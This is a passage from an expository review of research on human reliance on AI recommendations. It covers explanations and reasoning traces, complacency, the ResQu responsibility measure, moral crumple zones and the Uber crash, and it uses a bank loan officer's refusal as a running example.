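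More detail can also do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied complacency, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes suggested a new route. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third also saw how old the information was, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

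When participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing only the agent's reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the report removed the benefit, and people became about as complacent as those who had seen no reason. They also reported more trust. The age was ambiguous, since fog from an hour ago might have cleared or thickened. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the effect depended more on the person. Those who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others when they saw the agent's reasons.

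Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information that came with it. The information improved decisions only when people also had a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. This result suggests that people used the information mainly to check the recommendation.

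The loan officer can't assume she will get the same benefit. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment could compare the agent's plan with facts it had not taken into account. The officer can similarly consult the translator's tax returns, but she has no evidence on whether uneven deposits predict default. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that watching a machine-learning algorithm work may add to users' workload with little benefit. For these systems, they distinguish transparency from explainability, which requires the system to give a rationale.

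### Earlier experiments on explanations

Before language models wrote out their reasoning, most experiments explained an AI's answers with feature attributions, highlighted passages or short written reasons. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve on showing people only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

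In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether it helps people to see the whole model instead of an account of it. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how the formula weighted those facts. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were better at predicting its estimates. But participants who could see the weights were worse at noticing when the formula had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

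A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created content showed gains. Combinations also tended to gain when people were better than the AI on their own, and to lose when the AI was better. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no reliable difference to how well the combination performed.

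That result fits the formula well. A person who is worse than the AI at a task will usually struggle to spot the cases where the AI is wrong. But the average covers many explanations and tasks, so it doesn't show that every explanation is useless.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

The fluent prose that language models write could help reviewers, who can follow an argument more easily than a table of weights. It could also make wrong answers more convincing.

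Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers controlled. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources were a better safeguard because they reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones, though by less than explanations did.

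These were explanations of an answer, not reasoning traces. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested traces directly in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

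Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with one addition: the full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
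| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. The conclusion fits the results for the one-sided argument better, but even there the share of wrong answers accepted rose by only about four percentage points.

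Showing people arguments for and against looks more promising, since they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop in the share they accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

An AI that is right half the time is also easy to improve on. If people accepted right answers and wrong answers from an AI with 80% accuracy as often as they did from this one, those who saw the full trace would make the right judgement 69% of the time and those who saw both arguments 65%. Both groups would do better by accepting every answer. These figures are not predictions, because people would probably learn to accept more answers from a better system. But the best kind of explanation may depend on how often the AI is wrong.

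Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the trace helpful in 56.5% of cases and the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0%, even though the other model had written that argument without access to the original reasoning. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). An officer's feeling that she understands a recommendation may therefore be a poor reason to follow it.

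The effect of a trace also depended on what people already knew. On problems they said they couldn't solve, people who saw the trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. On problems they knew at once, people who saw the trace did worse, at 63.6% compared with 80.0%. Few responses were of this second kind, so the difference may not replicate, but it is a reason not to assume that experts benefit from seeing a trace.

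*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation by showing them one at a time. Participants chose the missing panel in visual puzzles. They could change their choice after seeing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy improved when they saw the answer but did not improve further when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. If the loan officer reacts the same way, a written reason will make her more confident in a refusal without making the refusal more likely to be right.

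Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, call this kind of effect a "fluency trap", in which a well-presented system gains trust without improving decisions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) looked for it by planting errors in models' reasoning and varying how confident the reasoning sounded. People's trust depended more on whether they agreed with the answer than on whether they detected the errors. A loan officer may therefore read a trace least critically when the recommendation confirms her own prejudice.

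### Why traces are hard to check

A raw trace can be tiring to read. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in models' reasoning found long traces repetitive and badly organised. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself or revisited earlier steps. Some checked the plan first, while others went straight to the main assumptions. They also searched the web and compared the reasoning with what they already knew, so they weren't relying on the trace alone to find errors.

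*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) measured how comprehensible people found different versions of a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces scored 3.46, compared with 4.55 for summaries and 4.56 for reasoning that the researchers could verify as correct. Being easier to read doesn't necessarily make a summary more useful for finding mistakes. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers slightly less accurately with a summary than with the full trace.

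Better presentation can help people follow a reasoning trace. *ReTrace* (2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams, and people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort than from the raw text. But people who can follow the reasoning may still not know whether the answer is right.

Even a reviewer who finds a mistake in a trace can wrongly conclude that the answer is incorrect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics problems for which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of one model's correct answers came with invalid traces, although it had learned only from valid ones. Another model, trained on traces with some of the words shuffled, was nearly as accurate, but none of its traces passed the check.

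These models were trained for an experiment, so the percentages don't carry over to a commercial system, though the difficulty probably does. If an officer overrules every recommendation whose trace contains an error, she will catch some wrong recommendations but also overrule some right ones. Both *w* and *r* in the formula go up, and with an accurate system she could easily lose more than she gains.

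In the newer results, as in the older ones, explanations tend to raise people's confidence or their acceptance of answers more than their ability to identify wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' small study is a partial exception, since people shown full traces accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old models. A more accurate model could make these problems worse for reviewers, because its errors would be rarer and each unnecessary correction would do the team more harm.

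### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations help people make better decisions in some experiments but not in others. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer.

In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, she must trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI highlights a path, she can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. She can accept the correct answers quickly and spend her time on the mazes where the AI has failed. The team can do well even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

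Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five maze-solving experiments with 731 people. Explanations made little difference to overreliance on easy mazes, but a highlighted path reduced it on hard ones, which took a lot of effort to solve from scratch. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much people could earn. So people who accept a wrong answer may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, rather than being careless. That decision is reasonable for an officer who has ten minutes and must write a note if she disagrees with the AI.

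Small changes to a task can make the same explanation much less useful. A highlighted path that runs into a wall shows that the AI's path is wrong, but there may still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld predict that highlighting the shortest path to one exit won't help much, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two. Highlighting the shortest paths to all three should help.

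The same is true of highlighted text. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer at once. But if it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the rest of the review to confirm it, because the reviewer may still have hated the film.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier research. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In 21 others, they judge that the explanation didn't allow verification, and the team didn't do better than both. One of these 21 was a lending task with feature-importance explanations, much like the nine points for uneven deposits that the officer might see. In the remaining three, including both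 of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the team did better than either alone, but it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed.

The list is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They also say that verification is a matter of degree, so a defender of the theory could claim that any unhelpful explanation hadn't made checking easy enough. Predictions like the one about the three exits are a fairer test. Still, the theory accounts well for Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers while explanations increased it, since a source lets readers check the answer elsewhere.

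An operator can compare information about fuel use, routes and fog with a map or a report, which may also explain why the vehicle experiments gave better results than most research on explanations. RoboLeader's explanation stopped helping when it included information that participants couldn't easily interpret.

Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone is making a single decision. That seems right for a claim like "the applicant's income was above the policy minimum last year", which the officer can check against the tax return. Verifiability doesn't help with a reason like the translator's dependence on one client, because the officer can confirm the dependence without learning whether it is a good reason to refuse.

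### Decisions that no reviewer can verify

No explanation could let the officer verify whether the translator would repay the loan, because repayment depends on future events, such as illness or losing a client, that neither the officer nor the system can observe.

Fok and Weld use a lending example to show the problem with judging reliance on an AI by its outcome. Suppose two applicants have identical files and the system predicts that neither will default. A loan officer approves both, and one of them defaults. Judged by the outcome, she was right to follow the system in one case and wrong in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which asks whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment, given what they could know at the time.

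On that standard, an officer needs to know when she is likely to do better than the system. Fok and Weld compare this to using a camera with automatic exposure, which usually works well but can go wrong in snow. An experienced photographer knows to switch to manual settings there. The loan system can go wrong in a similar way with self-employed applicants, but the officer can't learn this from experience because she gets no feedback on refusals.

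If the officer can't distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones at all, *r* and *w* in the formula are equal, and overruling some recommendations makes the team less accurate. With an 80% accurate system, overruling 10% of recommendations at random reduces the team's accuracy to 74%. She would do better to accept every recommendation, but then her review wouldn't make the decisions more accurate.

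The bank can avoid this by separating the parts of the decision that the officer can check from the forecast, which she can't. She can check whether the income figure is right, whether the agent read the tax return, and whether the applicant meets the lending policy. An explanation should link each of these claims to the relevant document so that checking takes seconds. To judge the forecast, she needs the system's track record with similar applicants.

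The bank could also show the officer the case for and against each decision instead of a single recommendation. Fok and Weld suggest that this kind of support may keep people from fixating on the system's answer, and Palod and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. The case for approving the translator would include her yearly total and her meeting every condition in the policy, both of which the officer can confirm. The case for refusing her would include her uneven deposits. The officer still couldn't verify the forecast, and weighing two arguments would take up more of her ten minutes. But she would see that the case for refusal depended on a claim about freelancers that nobody at the bank had tested.

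## How large is the human's own share in a joint decision?

If a bank officer signs whatever the system recommends, she formally decides every application, but anyone who knew the recommendations could have predicted all her decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) turns this idea into a measure of how much a person contributes to what she and a machine do together.

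### The uncertainty that the machine leaves

The measure uses *entropy*, a quantity from information theory for how uncertain an outcome is before anyone learns it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has about 0.29 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will rarely be surprised. In general, if the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is:

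H = −Σ p log₂ p

*Conditional entropy*, written H(Z|Y), is the uncertainty about Z that remains on average after someone learns Y. Douer and Meyer let Z be the final action and divide the machine's contribution into the information it acquires (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The human's causal responsibility is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

If the machine contributes only a recommendation, Y, the human's share becomes H(Z|Y)/H(Z). This ratio is 1 when the final action, Z, is independent of the recommendation and 0 when the recommendation determines it. Douer and Meyer assume that any remaining uncertainty comes from the human.

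Suppose the loan system recommends approval and refusal equally often, and the officer departs from each equally often. Half of her final decisions are approvals, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If she follows 95% of recommendations, then:

H(Z|Y) = −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29

Dividing by 1 leaves her share at 0.29. Other rates of agreement give these results:

| Recommendations she follows | Her share |
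|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

She departed from the system in only 5% of the applications, so a share of 0.29 doesn't mean that she decided 29% of them. An officer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends is as predictable as one who always obeys, which explains the odd result in the last row.

Douer and Meyer calculated what the human's share should be if that person is rational and knows how good the machine is. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. The operator's share falls as the machine gets better at telling the two apart. Once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator, her share drops below 20%. If they are equally good, her share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because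 poor advice helps her little. If timing doesn't matter, her share can be the same whether she has to authorise each attack or can only veto it.

These figures assume that the operator and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. If they don't, she should rely on the machine less, even if it is much more accurate than she is. The bank may have set its system to put avoiding defaults ahead of almost everything else, while the officer also cares about turning away good customers. In that case she has a reason to overrule the system even if it predicts defaults better than she does.

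### A large share can be a bad one

The measure reflects how much a person changes the outcome, not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose two officers each overrule 5 of every 100 recommendations from a system that is right 94% of the time. One overrules five of the six wrong recommendations, so 99 decisions are right, while the other overrules five correct ones, so only 89 are right. Both have the same share, as does a third officer who rolls a twenty-sided die for each recommendation and overrules it on a 20. An officer who ignored the system and decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1, the maximum.

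A low share doesn't prove that the officer is rubber-stamping either. She might read every file closely, form her own view, and find that a very good system nearly always agrees with her. Her share would be close to 0, even though she would have caught a serious error if there had been one.

The share is also an average. If the officer overrules the system only on applications from employees, her overall share may be substantial even though her share in decisions about the self-employed is zero. Douer and Meyer say that their measure isn't for judging a particular past event, and the translator's complaint is about one.

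Douer and Meyer describe another measure that does apply to single events. It sets an agent's causal responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would make the agent's action decisive. The officer's refusal was already decisive, since the translator would have got the loan if she had approved it, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. The recommendation was decisive too, because she would have approved the loan without it, so the system also scores 1. They set this measure aside because designers need to know what will happen on average. It suits the translator's question better, but it still measures only causation, so an officer who couldn't have known that the refusal was wrong gets the same score as one who refused out of spite.

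### What people contributed and what they thought they contributed

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predicted shares with what people actually did. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged rectangles on a screen and had to reject the defective ones. Defective rectangles tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of the good ones, and Douer and Meyer varied the overlap to make some students more accurate than others. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified each rectangle. Every student worked with both a weaker system, which was correct for 69% of items, and a stronger one, which was correct for 87%.

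| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The largest discrepancy is in the second row, where the students overestimated their own ability and gave the stronger system too little weight. They would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used an equally capable system with the same priorities. Their share was 43%, again far above the prediction. When the system had very different priorities and raised many false alarms, they relied on it much less, as the model predicts, and their share rose to 85%.

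Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. But a correlation shows only that the two rise and fall together, so it can be nearly perfect even if one prediction is off by 34 percentage points.

Douer and Meyer also measured the students' *subjective responsibility* by asking them to rate how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have managed without it. The average ratings correlated strongly with the average measured shares (0.94). The less accurate students rated their contribution at 4.3 out of 7 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the stronger one. How good the students thought the system was influenced these ratings most, more than how much they had actually contributed. An officer who has heard a lot of praise for the loan system might therefore feel that its decisions aren't really hers, however much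 work she does on the files.

These questions were about contribution, though, and a person can think she contributed little and still accept that she has to answer for the result. Students also answered a question about whether a person who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, even with the stronger system, less accurate students gave an average answer of 4.3 and more accurate ones 5.0, higher than their ratings of their own contribution (2.5 and 3.9). The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the students don't seem to have thought that a person's responsibility falls to the level of her contribution.

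Unlike the loan officer, the students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, so her sense of her own contribution may be much less accurate than theirs.

### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with a small share in a decision can take the blame for a failure she had limited control over, when she is the most visible human in the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person nearest to an automated system similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

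One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A blocked filter led to an automatic shutdown, then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automated system had information about the water level in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct display of it. Operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

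Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had indeed made it much worse, but the designers had left out the display, and the managers had known about the filter for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish points out that "human error" usually refers to the operator's error, although designers and managers are human too.

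Official definitions of failure can have the same effect. In aviation, Elish explains, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't make sense of the situation and crashes, the failure is officially the pilot's. Similarly, if the bank defined a correct process as one in which the system posts a recommendation and an officer reviews it, every wrongful refusal would count as a reviewing error.

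Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are more likely when the public learns of an accident immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

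The officer seems to have had a chance to prevent the translator from being refused. She had the file and the power to approve, and her name is on the letter.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

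The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver to act. Uber's system also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

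The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier removed a second person from its test cars, which gave the remaining driver more to do. It could have checked camera recordings of its drivers but rarely did. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's actions and decisions.

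About a week after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported.

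Elish presents this case as a moral crumple zone, but the NTSB's final report, published after she wrote, makes it look more mixed. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez could see the road and brake, and watching television was her choice. She had much more control than the loan officer has over a model whose reasons she can't see. But the NTSB also calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Elish cites research in which pilots became less aware as automation increased. A company that asks one person to watch a car drive itself around the same loop should expect that person's attention to wander.

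It seems most reasonable to blame both Vasquez and Uber. Her guilt doesn't make the company's decisions any better. Elish's idea is still useful as a warning against ending the inquiry once someone has found fault with the nearest person.

The case also shows a problem with using Douer and Meyer's measure to judge people who supervise machines. On an ordinary trip, a safety driver might never touch the controls, so her share would be close to zero whether she was perfectly attentive or watching television.

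### When can a bank fairly make the officer responsible?

A reviewer who lacks the time, information or standing to disagree has a small share in the decisions but full formal responsibility for them. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, and many campaigners and governments now call for *meaningful human control* over them. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, among others, promoted the idea. Douer and Meyer summarise it as requiring that commanders and operators have enough information to make conscious decisions and be able to intervene, and that designers build weapons that allow this.

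Having a human in the loop isn't enough to meet this standard. Douer and Meyer repeat an example from a primer on such weapons, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise an attack every time a light comes on. The operator has no control over the attacks because he knows only that the light is on.

They add that meaningful control requires a person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. That is right about the man with the button, but by that test, the attentive safety driver and the careful officer who agrees with a good system would lack control. Whether they have control depends on what they would do if the machine were wrong, as in Fischer and Ravizza's account. The bank could test this by giving officers some files in which the recommendation is clearly mistaken. If nearly all the officers miss the mistakes, the problem is probably the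 job rather than the officers.

The officer's formal responsibility is fair only if she has enough time and disagreeing with the system doesn't take her much longer than agreeing. At ten minutes per application, she gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. If she has to write a twenty-minute note each time she overrules the system, five notes take as much time as ten applications. The bank could remove this difference by asking instead for notes on a random sample of all her decisions, whether or not she followed the system.

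The officer also needs *access to the grounds* of the decision. An explanation of the score may help, but Douer and Meyer find that people have a substantial share only when they contribute something the machine lacks, such as their own information. The officer could get such information by phoning the translator and asking why her deposits are uneven. Knowing the system's error rate for self-employed people would help the officer decide when to call.

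Finally, she needs the authority to refuse. Engineers who study automation call it a *responsibility-authority double bind* when someone has to answer for a process but lacks the power to control it. The officer can formally approve any loan, but she isn't free to use that power if her manager marks her down for it. She should also be able to decline to sign and send the file to someone else when she can't judge whether the system is right.

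Vasquez largely had all three, so they may not be enough. A person must also be able to keep doing the task well. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time. A loan desk could rotate officers between reviewing recommendations and deciding some applications without the system.

Meeting these conditions may make decisions worse. In the experiments, the less accurate students who used the stronger system contributed more than they should have and made more mistakes than the system alone. Douer and Meyer think designers will have to choose between letting very capable machines act alone and limiting them so that people have a real part in the decision. They worry that designers will compromise by keeping people in the loop to satisfy regulations, without giving them real influence on the outcome, and that these people will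 then face liability and blame themselves when something goes wrong.

### Can a role carry more than its causal share?

A defender of the bank could reply that responsibility isn't meant to match causal contribution. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. This benefits passengers because one identifiable person has a duty to take care of the whole flight. Someone who accepts such a role can't excuse herself by pointing out how little she did. A night watchman who sleeps through a burglary, for example, is at fault because he did nothing to prevent it.

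This reply is right but incomplete. A small share by itself doesn't excuse anyone. It matters whether the share is small because the officer has stopped reading the files or because the bank has left her no time to read them.

Elish objects that control in aviation is now spread across many people and systems, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. But the aviation rule at least gives the pilot final authority. She can refuse to take off if she thinks the aircraft is unsafe, and she has years of training to help her judge that. The officer has the same kind of responsibility without comparable authority or training. Her role can still make her answerable to the translator, but it can't make her blameworthy for missing a fault she had no realistic way to find.

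The bank could assign responsibility more fairly by dividing the sign-off between two people. The officer would sign only for the parts she can check, such as the income figures. A senior manager who can see the system's error rates and has the power to withdraw it would sign for the decision to rely on its forecasts.

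## Whom do people blame, and does the word "teammate" change how they check?

Even if the bank divides the sign-off fairly, other people may divide the blame differently. Two research groups released experiments on this in 2026, with results that seem to conflict. One group found that people hold an employee more responsible for a mistake when she works with an AI than when she works with another person. The other found that some managers feel less accountable for documents, and check them less well, if they think an "AI employee" wrote them.

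### Blame in a lending team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team that handles loan applications at a bank. The second member was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for the rest. In the story, an internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing showed which member had caused it.

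In Studies 1 and 4, customers had complained of discriminatory lending. In Study 3, the team had lent people more than they could repay. Study 2 compared a serious error, in which the team falsified clients' finances, with a minor one, in which it used the wrong file numbers and another team had to work overtime. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how responsible the first team member was. That member was always human, and was either the participant or someone else:

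| Study | Who the first member was | Partner is an AI | Partner is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602 people), serious error | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor error | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296 people) | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (601 people) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |

People assigned the human 7 to 13 more points of responsibility when the partner was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues give the upper figure as 14 because their summary table lists a mean of 65.59 for the serious error in Study 2, while their text gives 64.59. The lower mean is probably right, since it fits the overall difference of 12.15 points they report for that study.

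In Studies 3 and 4, people who imagined themselves on the team took slightly more than half the responsibility when their partner was an AI and slightly less than half when it was a colleague. This may be surprising, since many people distrust AI and most would rather blame someone else for a mistake.

They also disagreed more about the AI. For the serious error in Study 2, most people split responsibility between two humans almost evenly, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. With an AI on the team, the standard deviation was about 23 points, so opinions varied widely around the average.

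Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the AI less responsible because they see it as less free to choose what it does. In Study 2, participants rated how autonomous each team member was, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. But the researchers didn't vary the AI's autonomy, and participants gave the ratings after assigning responsibility. Some may have rated the AI as less autonomous because they had just held it less responsible.

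Study 4 tested another explanation, that people excuse an AI because it lacks a mind. Participants rated how well the partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI scored about 3.6 out of 7 and the colleague between 4.6 and 5.0, but these ratings didn't explain how participants assigned responsibility. Philosophers who exempt machines from blame usually argue that machines lack understanding or consciousness, whereas these participants seem to have thought more about what the AI's position allowed it to do. Study 3 also found no sign that people took responsibility because working with an AI threatened their self-worth.

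Nyilasy and colleagues didn't preregister the studies, so readers can't tell which analyses they had planned. But the result went the same way in all six comparisons, and the data are public. A more serious limitation is that the slider made participants divide responsibility between two parties. Someone might think the employee was equally at fault in both stories but that a machine can't be at fault at all. They would then have to move the slider towards the employee when her partner was an AI, even though they didn't blame her more than in the other story. Participants also couldn't assign any responsibility to the bank or the developer.

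These judgements also don't show that the employee deserved more blame, because the stories gave no reason to blame one member more than the other. The participants' reasoning resembles the control condition, but they may have applied it only to the AI. They noticed that an AI works within limits that others set, but so does a loan officer with ten minutes per application. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if a story described the human as bound by procedure. This would be worth testing, because such a story would describe the officer's job better than the original ones do.

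### Does seeing the reasons change the blame?

Nobody in these stories learned why the AI acted as it did. Nyilasy and colleagues list explainability among the conditions future experiments should vary. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha had already varied it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people. Explainability made no difference to how much people blamed the AI system, its developers or its users.

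This suggests that the public may not accept opacity as an excuse. The translator, for example, may not be satisfied if the bank says its model is hard to interpret. But the finding doesn't refute the philosophical argument that opacity can reduce the officer's blame, since people may overlook what she could and couldn't know.

A closer test of Baum and colleagues' argument would keep the refusal the same and vary only what the officer saw. In one version she would see only a score, and in the other she would see that the system marked the applicant down for uneven monthly deposits and refuse the loan anyway. Their argument implies that she is more to blame in the second version. The autonomy account's prediction is less clear, because a stated reason might make the AI seem more like a colleague who made a choice, or make it more obvious that the AI was following a rule.

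### When people can name someone else

Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a survey in which Wharton School researchers asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when an AI system makes a consequential error. About a quarter each named the employee who used the system, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team. Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

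When people can name someone further up the organisation, most don't blame the person closest to the machine. It would still be hard to say who was to blame for the translator's refusal, because the officer, her manager and the bank's risk staff each got roughly the same number of votes. The developer got few, although the original problem was in his training records. Respondents may have been thinking of systems that a company sets up and instructs for itself.

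The answer should also depend on what the employee did. *Entrepreneur* describes a US retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers. Whoever wrote those instructions is an obvious person to ask about the mistake, whereas the loan officer wrote no instructions and had no say in how the model treated income.

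This kind of disagreement is a practical problem even before anything goes wrong. If the officer and the risk team each think the other is responsible for the model's errors, neither has much reason to look for the pattern in refusals of self-employed people.

### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

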